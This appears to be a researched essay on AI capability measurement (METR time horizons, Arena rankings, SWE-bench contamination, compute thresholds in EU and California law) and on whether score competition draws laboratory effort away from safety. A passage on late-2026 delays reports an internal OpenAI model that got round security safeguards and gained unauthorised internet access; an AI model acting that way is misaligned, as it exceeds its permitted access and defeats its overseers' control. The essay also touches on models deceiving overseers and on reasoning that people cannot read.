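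METR's chart could still contribute to the trend it measures if its rising curve attracts investment, which buys computing power and so raises the curve further. The last two steps are well established, but there is no evidence for the first. The chart may even slow the trend, since Nguyen and Fithian credit it with helping to start the campaign to slow AI development, and name the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders among those it influenced. If the campaign succeeded, the chart would have helped to break its own trend, a risk the people behind the semiconductor roadmap did not face.

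### What governments conclude from the trend

More than 100 experts wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), with advice from a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies. Fox calls METR's chart a key reference for the report. It says programming agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. This is a much more modest claim than the headlines made. It is also close to METR's 80 per cent figures at the time, so the word "reliably" is more justified here than in the newspaper.

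The report makes no recommendation based on the trend. It warns of an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release tests don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. It offers four scenarios for 2030, developed with the OECD, that range from stagnation to acceleration. It also describes a dilemma for governments, which may adopt useless or harmful rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait for proof. A fast trend makes waiting more dangerous but doesn't show which rules would work.

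Britain's AI Security Institute measured a trend of its own in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, using the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, and the institute wrote that it was unclear whether a new, faster trend had begun. An estimate that shrinks by 40 per cent in three months would make a poor legal standard, but it is good enough for deciding whether hospitals and power companies should fix their software this year or next.

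### The number that became law

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, the two best-known laws on frontier AI, attach duties to training compute rather than to time horizons. An earlier executive order, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

Legislators could base a legal threshold on training compute because a developer knows it in advance. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A developer has to choose both figures before reserving the chips. Two auditors with the same records should reach nearly the same answer, and there are no test questions for a model to memorise. A high threshold also spares universities and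 small companies, which can't afford that much compute.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024) recommend using compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, but not to decide by itself what safeguards a model needs. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Sara Hooker (2024) doubts that compute works even as a filter, because its relationship to risk is uncertain and changes quickly. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, seemed to agree with Hooker in September 2024, when he vetoed the bill SB 1047 partly because a focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 compute threshold but imposes lighter duties.

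| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Effect of crossing it | The law presumes systemic risk, and the developer can contest this | The model counts as a frontier model, with the most duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Main duties | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, report critical safety incidents |
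| Maximum fine | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |
| Who can change the threshold | The European Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object | The legislature, with yearly advice from the state's Department of Technology |
| Start | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 | January 2026 |

DeepSeek R1 shows that a capable model can fall below these thresholds. Taboga notes that it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, and DeepSeek trained the underlying model on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations (6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion). The final stage of training, which taught the model to reason, added about 5 per cent. So on DeepSeek's own figures, which some analysts doubt, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science used about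 a third of the computation set by the EU threshold and a thirtieth of that set by California's.

DeepSeek was short of chips and had its own reasons to economise, but a developer could also set out to avoid the rules. It could stop training at 9 × 10^24 operations. It could train a small model on the answers of a large one, which passes on some of the ability for far less computation. It could also let the model spend longer on each answer, since neither threshold counts computation at the time of use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that improvements since January 2025 have increasingly come from longer computation per answer and from refinement after the main training run, which lets developers get more ability out of a model below the threshold.

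No developer is publicly known to have limited the computing power used in training to avoid either law. A leading laboratory that trained with a tenth of the computing power would probably lose far more in sales than it would save in staff time on reports and tests. The temptation is stronger for a smaller company whose planned model would land just above the legal threshold.

Under EU law, the Commission can decide that a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, based on criteria that may include benchmark results, the model's autonomy and its number of users. A capability score can therefore matter in EU law, but only through a decision that officials have to make and defend. SB 53 has no equivalent provision, so if a dangerous model fell below its threshold, at 5 × 10^25 operations for example, California's main option would be to amend the law.

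A fixed threshold also gets worse at identifying capable models over time. As computing gets cheaper, more ordinary models cross it, and Epoch AI had counted over 30 models above 10^25 operations by mid-2025. Better training methods let developers build more of the capable models without crossing it. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Raising the threshold would exclude more ordinary models, but it would also leave more of the capable ones below it.

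These are serious faults, but a law based on time horizons would have had a stranger one, because a developer's duties could have changed when its model had not. Suppose a legislature had placed duties on the developer of any model with a horizon above three hours. In August 2025 the nonprofit METR measured GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes, so OpenAI would have had no duties for that model. In January 2026 METR changed its set of tasks and the figure rose to 3 hours 34 minutes, which would have brought GPT-5 under the law. OpenAI would have had a very strong legal case against those duties, and METR would have come under enormous pressure over which tasks to include. Like the credit rating agencies after the 1930s, METR would also have had a captive market, regardless of the quality of its measurements.

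A metric without legal force can be revised as fast as AI changes. METR can replace its tasks and publish corrections, at worst embarrassing commentators who cited the old figures. But people can also ignore the metric or extrapolate it to 2037, depending on whether they like it. A metric written into law has to stay stable long enough for companies to plan around it and courts to enforce it, so legislators chose one that was easy to verify over others that came closer to what worried them. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must give its first advice on whether to update the state's definition.

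## How do AI laboratories change what they do in order to score well?

A laboratory can avoid some paperwork by staying below a compute threshold, and it can win customers by ranking high on a leaderboard. Laboratories can raise a score in four ways. They can build a better model, or train one for a particular test, which may teach it little else. They can also train it on the test's own questions and answers, which researchers call contamination and which often happens by accident. Finally, they can collect several results and publish the best one.

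Some recent gains clearly come from better models. In METR's pilot study, for example, people achieved the same results much faster with Claude Fable 5 than with the older Opus 4.6. Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation, because the study measured how much people got done. Anthropic would have wanted a more useful model even without benchmarks, though, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from competing for scores. The other three responses are easier to connect to a particular score, and the fullest record of them comes from Arena's leaderboard.

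### From votes to a rating

Visitors to Arena type a prompt and get answers from two unnamed models side by side. They can continue the conversation before voting for one of the models, a tie or "both are bad", as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes. The site picks the two models and shows their names only after the vote, so a famous name can't influence it.

Simply counting wins would be unfair, because a model could do well by meeting weak opponents. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model instead, a statistical method for ranking players from paired contests, similar to the Elo system in chess. Each model has a rating *R*, and the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the gap between their ratings:

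*P*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A) / 400))

Arena's software finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely. Two models with equal ratings each have a 50 per cent chance of winning a vote between them, and a 100-point lead raises the higher-rated model's chance to 64 per cent. Gaps near the top are often smaller than that. *Arena-Rank*, published under the company's former name, LMArena, includes an example based on votes released in July 2025. First place had 1124 points and ninth place had 1067, so the leader had only a 58 per cent chance of beating the ninth-placed model.

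Voters may also reward an answer for its style. In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, added four style features to the rating formula: an answer's length and its numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists (LMSYS, 2024). The software estimates how much each feature helps and removes that advantage from the ratings, but it can't correct for features it doesn't measure, such as a cheerful tone.

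### The Llama 4 model that Meta didn't release

When Meta launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1417 for a version of one of them, Maverick, which put that version second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduces in *Llama 4*, Meta attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", but many people assumed it belonged to the model they could download. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, the experimental version gave longer, more expressive answers full of emojis, while the public one was more concise.

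Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then tested the public version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The two versions were closer in quality than their ranks suggest, because many of the models between them had nearly the same score.

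According to Arena, Meta had tuned a model for Arena's voters and chose to advertise that model's score. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports his explanation that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Each score could therefore be genuine even though no single model had achieved them all.

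### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Later that April, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported that Meta had tested 27 anonymous models on Arena in the run-up to Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They began the project after noticing that Arena seemed to show voters their model less often than its rivals.

The team combined data on about two million battles, as Arena calls its contests, with leaderboard records from January 2024 to April 2025. These covered 243 public models from 42 developers but no private tests. To find those, the researchers collected 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and repeatedly asked the unnamed models who had made them. Some models may have answered wrongly. Besides Meta's 27, the researchers counted 10 from Google and none from an academic laboratory.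 They found 16 more from Meta on Arena's separate image leaderboard. The search coincided with Llama 4's launch, so other companies may have tested just as many models before their own launches.

A developer could test several variants of a model privately, see how each scored, and publish only the best. This resembles ratings shopping, except that the laboratory submits different models to the same evaluator instead of one product to different evaluators.

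Private tests also brought in data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of the data from Arena's battles and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 per cent. On the busiest days, Arena included a single Google or OpenAI model in 34 per cent of battles, whereas Reka, a small company, never got above 3.3 per cent. A company that runs its own model sees every prompt visitors send to that model, but developers whose models ran on someone else's servers could often get from Arena only a fifth of the data on their models.

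Old Arena prompts are useful to laboratories because visitors repeat some of them. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3 per cent appeared again word for word in January. To measure the benefit of training on Arena data, researchers trained three copies of a small language model on mixtures containing 0, 30 and 70 per cent Arena data. On 500 difficult prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge, the copies beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 per cent of the time. The gain didn't carry over to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, on which the copies scored 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 per cent.

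The experiment shows what training on Arena data can do, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI or Google trained this way. MMLU is also an odd test of wider benefit, because people chatting with a model rarely want it to pick from four options. The copies trained on more Arena data may really have become better to talk to.

The researchers found a separate source of error in how Arena retires models. The Bradley-Terry method can use shared opponents to rank two models that were never compared directly, but only if the conditions of comparison stay similar. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9 to 43.5 per cent. A model retired before this change keeps a rating based on the old mixture of prompts, which can distort the ratings of models that remained on the leaderboard. Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though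 it officially listed only 47 as retired.

### What the best of 27 gains by luck

Suppose a laboratory submits *n* equally good variants. Each variant's measured rating is its true rating plus an independent random error, whose typical size is the standard error, *σ*. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest measured rating will exceed the true rating by *σ* × *E*(*n*) on average, where *E*(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard bell curve. For 27 variants, *E*(*n*) is about 2.0.

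| Variants tested | Expected gain in standard errors | Points, if *σ* = 11 | Points, if *σ* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 6 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 8 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 9 |

Both values of *σ* come from real ratings. Singh and colleagues secretly submitted the same model twice, and each copy's rating had a 95 per cent range of about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. In the July 2025 example, the experimental Llama 4 Maverick had many more votes and a standard error of 4. An extra 22 points would have lifted the tenth model in that example to fourth place, but an extra 8 only to ninth.

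The two identical copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. A 17-point gap is unremarkable when the errors are this large. Two different variants of a bigger model scored 1059 and 1097. That gap is a little over twice its standard error, so luck alone is a less convincing explanation.

Real variants differ in quality, which raises the best score and makes luck a smaller part of it. Suppose the true ratings of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 11 points, the same as the measurement error. The best measured rating will then be about 31 points above the average variant's true rating, and half of that excess will be luck. The other half will come from Arena voters' real preference for the chosen variant, which people who use the model for work may not share.

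The errors aren't fully independent either. Variants tested in the same week face similar visitors and opponents, so some of their luck is shared. Shared luck moves all their scores in the same direction, so a laboratory gains less from picking the best one than the table suggests. But a laboratory can also study how voters reacted to its early variants and build later ones to suit them. The formula leaves out this effect, which could easily matter more than luck over 27 attempts.

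### Arena's reply, and the rules since

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed most of the findings. It estimated that private testing adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expected new votes to remove that gain. If a model keeps its early votes and then collects as many new ones, the expected gain from luck halves. Arena has the better case on the size of this gain. Singh and colleagues had simulated much larger gains, but they chose the spread of the simulated ratings themselves, and their text gives about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another.

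Arena's defence of its rules is weaker. It replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for. But it also promised to state explicitly in future that everyone could test multiple variants, which suggests that the old policy hadn't made this clear. Small laboratories may have missed the opportunity because they didn't know about it.

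The two sides also gave very different figures for open models' share of battles, mostly because they defined "open" differently. Arena put the share at 40.9 per cent and objected to a figure of 8.8 per cent from Singh and colleagues, whose estimate covers only fully open-source models and rises to 38.6 per cent when open-weight models are included.

Arena's last major objection was that the training experiment used a fixed set of prompts and a machine judge, with no human votes. The researchers had picked those prompts because results on them normally have a 98.6 per cent correlation with Arena's ranking. But training for a test can break this kind of correlation, so nobody outside the laboratories knows how much Arena data raises a score on Arena itself.

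Arena has since changed how it counts votes, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). In July 2025 it began discarding most copies of very common prompts, which removed about 10 per cent of votes, and giving more weight to battles between models that appear less often. In September 2025 it started excluding people whose votes looked arbitrary. It also began marking the score of any model it had tested anonymously as "preliminary" until the public version had collected enough new votes.

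Arena's policy as of 30 April, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), addresses the Llama 4 problem. Developers that want a leaderboard score before release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If the models differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. The policy also commits Arena to a public list of retired models.

Singh and colleagues most urgently asked Arena to publish every result, including the private ones. They also wanted a strict limit on private variants, perhaps three at a time for each developer. Arena has adopted neither proposal. A later version of its policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test multiple variants, withdraw one during a test and receive the results privately. Arena also gives them conversation data from these tests to help improve their models. The new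 rules make a lucky score less likely to last, but laboratories can still learn what Arena's voters like and train for it.

### When the answers are in the training data

SWE-bench, a programming benchmark from 2023, consists of real bug reports from 12 public software projects. A model gets a report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and it succeeds if its own fix passes hidden tests. In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of 500 of the problems, and scores on it soon became standard in announcements of new models. But the projects are public, so the original fixes are on the web, where laboratories collect training data.

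OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a test for contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem, for up to 15 turns each. In some cases, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the problem. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when the prompt identified it only by its ID. In another case, GPT-5.2 had information from the project's release notes, and its written reasoning mentioned an option that the hidden tests required but the bug report never named.

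OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model often failed and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent of them. These roughly 82 problems make up 16 per cent of the benchmark, so a model that had never seen the answers would struggle to score much above 84 per cent. The best published score was already 80.9 per cent. Near that limit, a higher score may come from remembering more of the answers instead of from better programming.

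None of this required anyone to cheat, because a laboratory that trains on public code has to make an effort to keep such material out. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro too, and *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of that benchmark's tasks are broken.

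### Fourteen tasks on METR's chart

A laboratory can prepare a model for a type of question without seeing the answers. *How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025, argues that METR's chart was vulnerable to this kind of preparation. The best models' time horizons that year mostly fell between one and four hours, and METR had only 14 tasks of that length. Its published task descriptions showed that most tasks in roughly this range were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering. A laboratory could have bought similar problems from a data supplier and trained on them.

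A few tasks could have made a difference to a model's measured horizon. If a model solved 7 of the 14 tasks and then, after practice, 9, its success rate in that range would rise from 50 to 64 per cent. If those tasks alone determined the curve, and its slope were 0.7 as in the earlier example, the model's horizon would grow by nearly 80 per cent, or about six months' progress at the original pace. The real effect would be smaller because METR fits the curve to all its tasks.

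According to the post, a gap in training may have lowered one model's score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60 per cent of tasks that take one to two hours, but METR put its horizon at just 59 minutes because it solved none of the tasks that take two to four hours. There were only six of these longer tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests. The post's author suspects that Anthropic had avoided training the model for such work because hackers could misuse the skill. If so, a safety precaution made the model look less capable on METR's chart.

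All this shows that laboratories have an opportunity to raise their models' time horizons, but there is no evidence that any has used it. The post accuses no laboratory of doing so and notes that laboratories probably have other reasons to train models in programming and security. Such training can also bring real improvement in those fields, but it would be a mistake to expect the same progress in work the models weren't trained to do. In the comments, one of the original paper's authors agreed that the number and range of tasks were among the main reasons people overrate time horizons.

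### When rankings can be trusted

Models' rankings have often held up under this kind of pressure even when their scores have not. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt describes the evidence in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. For most of the 2010s, researchers competed to classify the photographs in a dataset called ImageNet. They repeatedly reused the same public test data, which statisticians advise against. Scores did not carry over to other datasets, even similar ones, but models that did better on ImageNet generally did better elsewhere too. Researchers then built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data that matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

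*SHELF* (2026) found something similar with 24 models that convert text into numbers for searching and sorting. Their ranking on synthetic library data was close to their rankings on two collections of real text, though the two real-text rankings were closer to each other.

The ImageNet record is good evidence that competition over a benchmark can produce real improvement, and it helps a buyer who only wants to know which model is better. An employer who reads "four hours" on METR's chart, or a regulator who asks whether a model can carry out a dangerous task, also needs the measured level of performance to be right, and those levels don't carry over.

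Even the rankings are less reliable for language models. All the designs in the ImageNot experiment trained on the same data, but each laboratory now chooses its own training data and rarely reveals it. Hardt compares the result to an exam in which a weaker student who crammed beats a better one who didn't. The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick, in 2nd and 32nd place, differed in much this way. Hardt recommends training every model on the same practice material before the test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a version of this method that needs no practice material with answers. It made the rankings on two sets of mathematics problems much more alike. But outsiders often can't retrain a closed model, so they would need the laboratories' help.

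Language-model benchmarks also tend to combine many tasks into one ranking. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular combined benchmarks can change the order of the leading models, just as a candidate with no chance of winning an election can change who wins.

Using models as judges causes further trouble. In June 2026 Arena launched Agent Arena, which ranks models partly by how they behave while carrying out tasks for users. Arena found that one of its scores rewarded models for fixing a mistake after a user complained but not for getting things right the first time, and it changed the formula in September. In October it began using a language model instead of simple rules to spot failed computer commands. Hardt warns that such judges are biased in their own favour. Statistical methods can correct for this bias using some human judgements, but when the new models are at least as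 good as the judge, even the best method helps no more than doubling the number of human judgements would.

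## Does a dominant capability score draw effort away from safety?

A laboratory that builds 27 variants of a model to see which one Arena's voters prefer is using staff, chips and time that could have gone into checking whether the model is safe. Whether competition for scores reduces safety work overall depends on how the two kinds of work affect each other, which economists have a standard way to model.

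*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) tries to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they could measure output and pay for it. In one example, a teacher's pay depends on pupils' test scores. The tests cover basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so the teacher has a reason to drop whatever the tests leave out. A school that cares about both may do better to pay a flat salary and rely on the teacher's own wish to teach well. The paper proves an extreme version of this for a builder. If a homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not how much care the builder takes, and careless work is worthless, the best contract has no bonus for punctuality.

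The argument assumes that the two tasks compete for the same attention. Economists call tasks substitutes when effort on one makes further effort on the other more costly, and complements when it makes it cheaper. To apply this to AI, let *c* be a laboratory's effort on capability and *s* its effort on safety. The laboratory earns *a* for each unit of capability effort and *b* for each unit of safety effort:

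reward = *a* × *c* + *b* × *s*

cost = (*c*² + *s*²) / 2 + *g* × *c* × *s*

The number *g* is positive if the tasks compete and negative if they help each other. A laboratory that wants the largest difference between reward and cost will choose

*c* = (*a* − *g* × *b*) / (1 − *g*²)

*s* = (*b* − *g* × *a*) / (1 − *g*²)

A dominant capability score raises *a*, the reward for capability, because customers and investors pay more for capability they can see. In the table, the reward for safety stays at *b* = 1.

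| | Reward for capability (*a*) | Capability effort (*c*) | Safety effort (*s*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks compete (*g* = 0.5) | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| | 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Tasks help each other (*g* = −0.5) | 1.0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| | 1.5 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

When the tasks compete, safety effort halves even though the reward for safety has not fallen. That reward would have to rise from 1 to 1.25 to bring safety effort back to 0.67. When the tasks help each other, the same capability score increases safety effort.

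That may still not be enough, because capability effort grows faster in both cases. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a toy model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe only while the most capable system it could handle safely is more capable than any it has built. If effort translates evenly into progress on each side, capability pulls ahead of safety by 1.00 in the first half of the table and by 0.33 in the second. So a capability score could make a laboratory less safe while increasing its safety research, even if all safety work also helped capability and all capability work also helped safety.

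Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss two remedies besides a flat salary, which nobody can impose on a laboratory. An employer can restrict the competing activity or give hard-to-measure work to different people. Laboratories already have separate safety teams, whose members don't lose pay when a rival tops a leaderboard. This separation protects the researchers' attention but not their budget, since the same managers still decide how many people and chips each team gets.

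### Which safety work competes with capability?

Safety and capability research compete most clearly for chips. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. His main scenario allocates them 50, 5 and 45 per cent respectively, but the 5 per cent for safety is an assumption. He cites one laboratory's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 per cent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure doesn't separate safety research from the laboratory's other internal work.

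Gan assumes that research speeds up with the square root of its computing power, so doubling the chips makes it about 40 per cent faster. On that assumption, moving five percentage points of a laboratory's computing power from capability to safety would double the computing power for safety and slow capability research by only about 5 per cent. The chips could also come from those used to serve customers, so even a laboratory with no interest in rankings would have a commercial reason to keep safety research small.

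Safety research also needs time. *Against racing to AGI* points out that researchers can use today's AI systems to study safety, but only until better systems replace them. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation.

Other safety work improves capability. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make AI systems follow people's intentions. In OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT, people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives the example of models that write out their reasoning before they answer, which improves their performance and lets people check on them by reading it. The paper also acknowledges that safer designs can reduce performance. If models came to reason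 better in a form that people couldn't read, a laboratory would have to choose between better performance and readable reasoning.

Capability can help safety too. *The Checklist*, an essay on what Anthropic would have to do to succeed at AI safety, argues that safety work depends heavily on access to frontier technology. For example, studying how advanced models deceive their overseers requires an advanced model. The argument is reasonable, but people can also use it to justify almost any amount of capability research.

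A capability score is likely to shift safety work towards whatever also improves the product. Protecting a model from theft doesn't improve its answers, and neither does delaying its release for testing, so neither raises the score.

Publications fit this prediction loosely. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Safety and reliability made up 20 per cent of the papers from AI companies (255 of 1,272) and 14 per cent of those from universities (438 of 3,140). But the companies concentrated on alignment (making models behave as people intend) and testing, and wrote little about risks that appear after release.

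*Whose Safety?* (2026) finds a similar shift across the whole field. Between 2020 and 2025, papers on understanding how models work fell from 55.9 to 32.5 per cent of safety research, and the most theoretical work fell from 17.6 to 0.6 per cent. Robustness, defence, control of capabilities and threat modelling together rose from 18 to 60 per cent. Chatbots explain much of this shift even without leaderboards, because a company needs defences when millions of people try to misuse its product. The number of papers in an area may also have grown even as its share fell, and these figures exclude work that laboratories don't publish.

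If capability and safety strongly helped or hindered each other in practice, a laboratory's more capable models should be clearly safer or clearly more dangerous than its weaker ones. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) tested this on about 40 models from 12 organisations. Within an organisation, the correlation between capability and safety scores averaged −0.14 on a test for misaligned behaviour and +0.26 on a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's rules). The sign varied between organisations. Models with similar capability scores also differed considerably in safety depending on who had made them. Safety scores are imperfect, and they measure results rather than effort, but the pattern suggests that a laboratory can choose how safe to make a model of a given ability.

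### What laboratories have done under pressure

There seems to be no public data series on the staff, money or chips that each laboratory devotes to safety. The evidence on effort inside laboratories consists of promises, leaks and a few announced decisions.

In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI over four years. It dissolved the team doing that research in May 2024. Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI never supplied the promised share and repeatedly turned down requests for chips. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". New products were competing with safety for chips, but nobody involved blamed a benchmark.

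There is a similar anecdote about testing time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to check its latest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. The people it interviewed blamed competition. OpenAI answered that automation had made its tests more efficient, which could also be true. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning think laboratories have often not deployed safeguards on models they use internally before release. None of this evidence measures a trend.

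In the best-documented decisions of late 2026, AI companies delayed training for safety reasons. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off the main training run of its next model from November until at least January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted the time to strengthen security and alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted the delay. The announcement came eleven days after Anthropic went public, when a company might be expected to avoid bad news about its next product.

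Outsiders can't easily check how much Anthropic gave up by delaying pretraining. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the relevant passage on LessWrong. One reader there asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of training and would use its chips for the next stage anyway. Another thought a fake pause would be too risky because an employee would expose it. A third wrote that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capability to safety, which would be better evidence of a change in effort than a postponed start date.

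A six-week delay would barely show on METR's chart. At the pace METR reported in November, time horizons grow by about 30 per cent in six weeks, which is well within the margins of error on the leading models. A laboratory that delays a release by six weeks loses sales and part of its lead over rivals, but it would lose these even if nobody published time horizons.

Anthropic also said that after training each model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a legal version of this delay. A developer would file a fingerprint of a new model with an auditor and could then use the model only for safety testing, for at least ten days at first and perhaps eventually for 90. This is Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy of restricting the competing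 activity. If every laboratory has to wait, none loses ground to the others by spending the time on testing.

### Can competition reward safety instead?

The table holds the reward for safety constant, but competition could raise it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. He claims a similar but weaker effect among customers and the media.

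Amodei admits that this works better for the leading company and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this admission undermines the strategy. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races at once, one for capability and one for safety practices he considers badly inadequate. He also suspects that some candidates mention a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give the other companies a false idea of the practice's importance.

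In the model's terms, Amodei thinks Anthropic's success raises *b*, the reward for safety, and Mowshowitz thinks it raises *a*, the reward for capability, by more. When the tasks compete with *g* = 0.5, safety effort rises only if *b* grows by more than half as much as *a*. Neither has evidence on the relative size of the two effects, and Amodei has more reason than anyone to believe his own account of recruitment.

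Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that competition limits what one company can do. Futurism quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". OpenAI's April 2025 framework likewise allowed it to adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Companies with such policies watch their rivals' capabilities closely, and a public score makes that easier.

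### Does publishing time horizons speed up the race?

Some people who work on AI safety think METR should worry that its time horizon draws effort away from safety. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026), a June essay by someone who had built one of METR's tasks, examines who has used the time horizon and for what. Its main examples are the New York Times profile, an article in The Atlantic on whether AI is a bubble, and Sequoia's essay. The author sees little sign that such writing stresses safety more than other writing about frontier AI, and thinks the chart has probably brought more venture capital into the field.

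The essay treats the chart as a self-fulfilling forecast, like Moore's law, so its argument doesn't depend on laboratories training on METR's tasks. Investors and AI companies gain from knowing the trend, while the public bears much of the risk. The author concedes that governments also use the chart and might act on it in the public's interest, but still concludes that it increases the danger on balance, and is "less proud" of having contributed to it. The author recommends measurements that favour a particular direction for AI, such as tests of how well people can monitor a model.

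In another online discussion, a critic found the chart useful for forecasting but thought the skill it measures was close to the last one laboratories should compete over. A model with a long time horizon can do long stretches of software work, and much of the work of building better AI is software work.

A METR staff member replied, in a personal capacity, that the project's impact was "still highly net positive". They argued that laboratories already believed AI could soon help to build its successors and were openly working towards that, while the public didn't know it was possible. In their view, outsiders therefore learned much more from the published trend than the laboratories did. If the chart mainly drove investment in such work, they said, companies would ask METR how to make their models more autonomous, business customers would choose suppliers by time horizon, and leaked plans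 would set targets such as 16 hours by the second quarter. As far as the staff member knew, none of this had happened.

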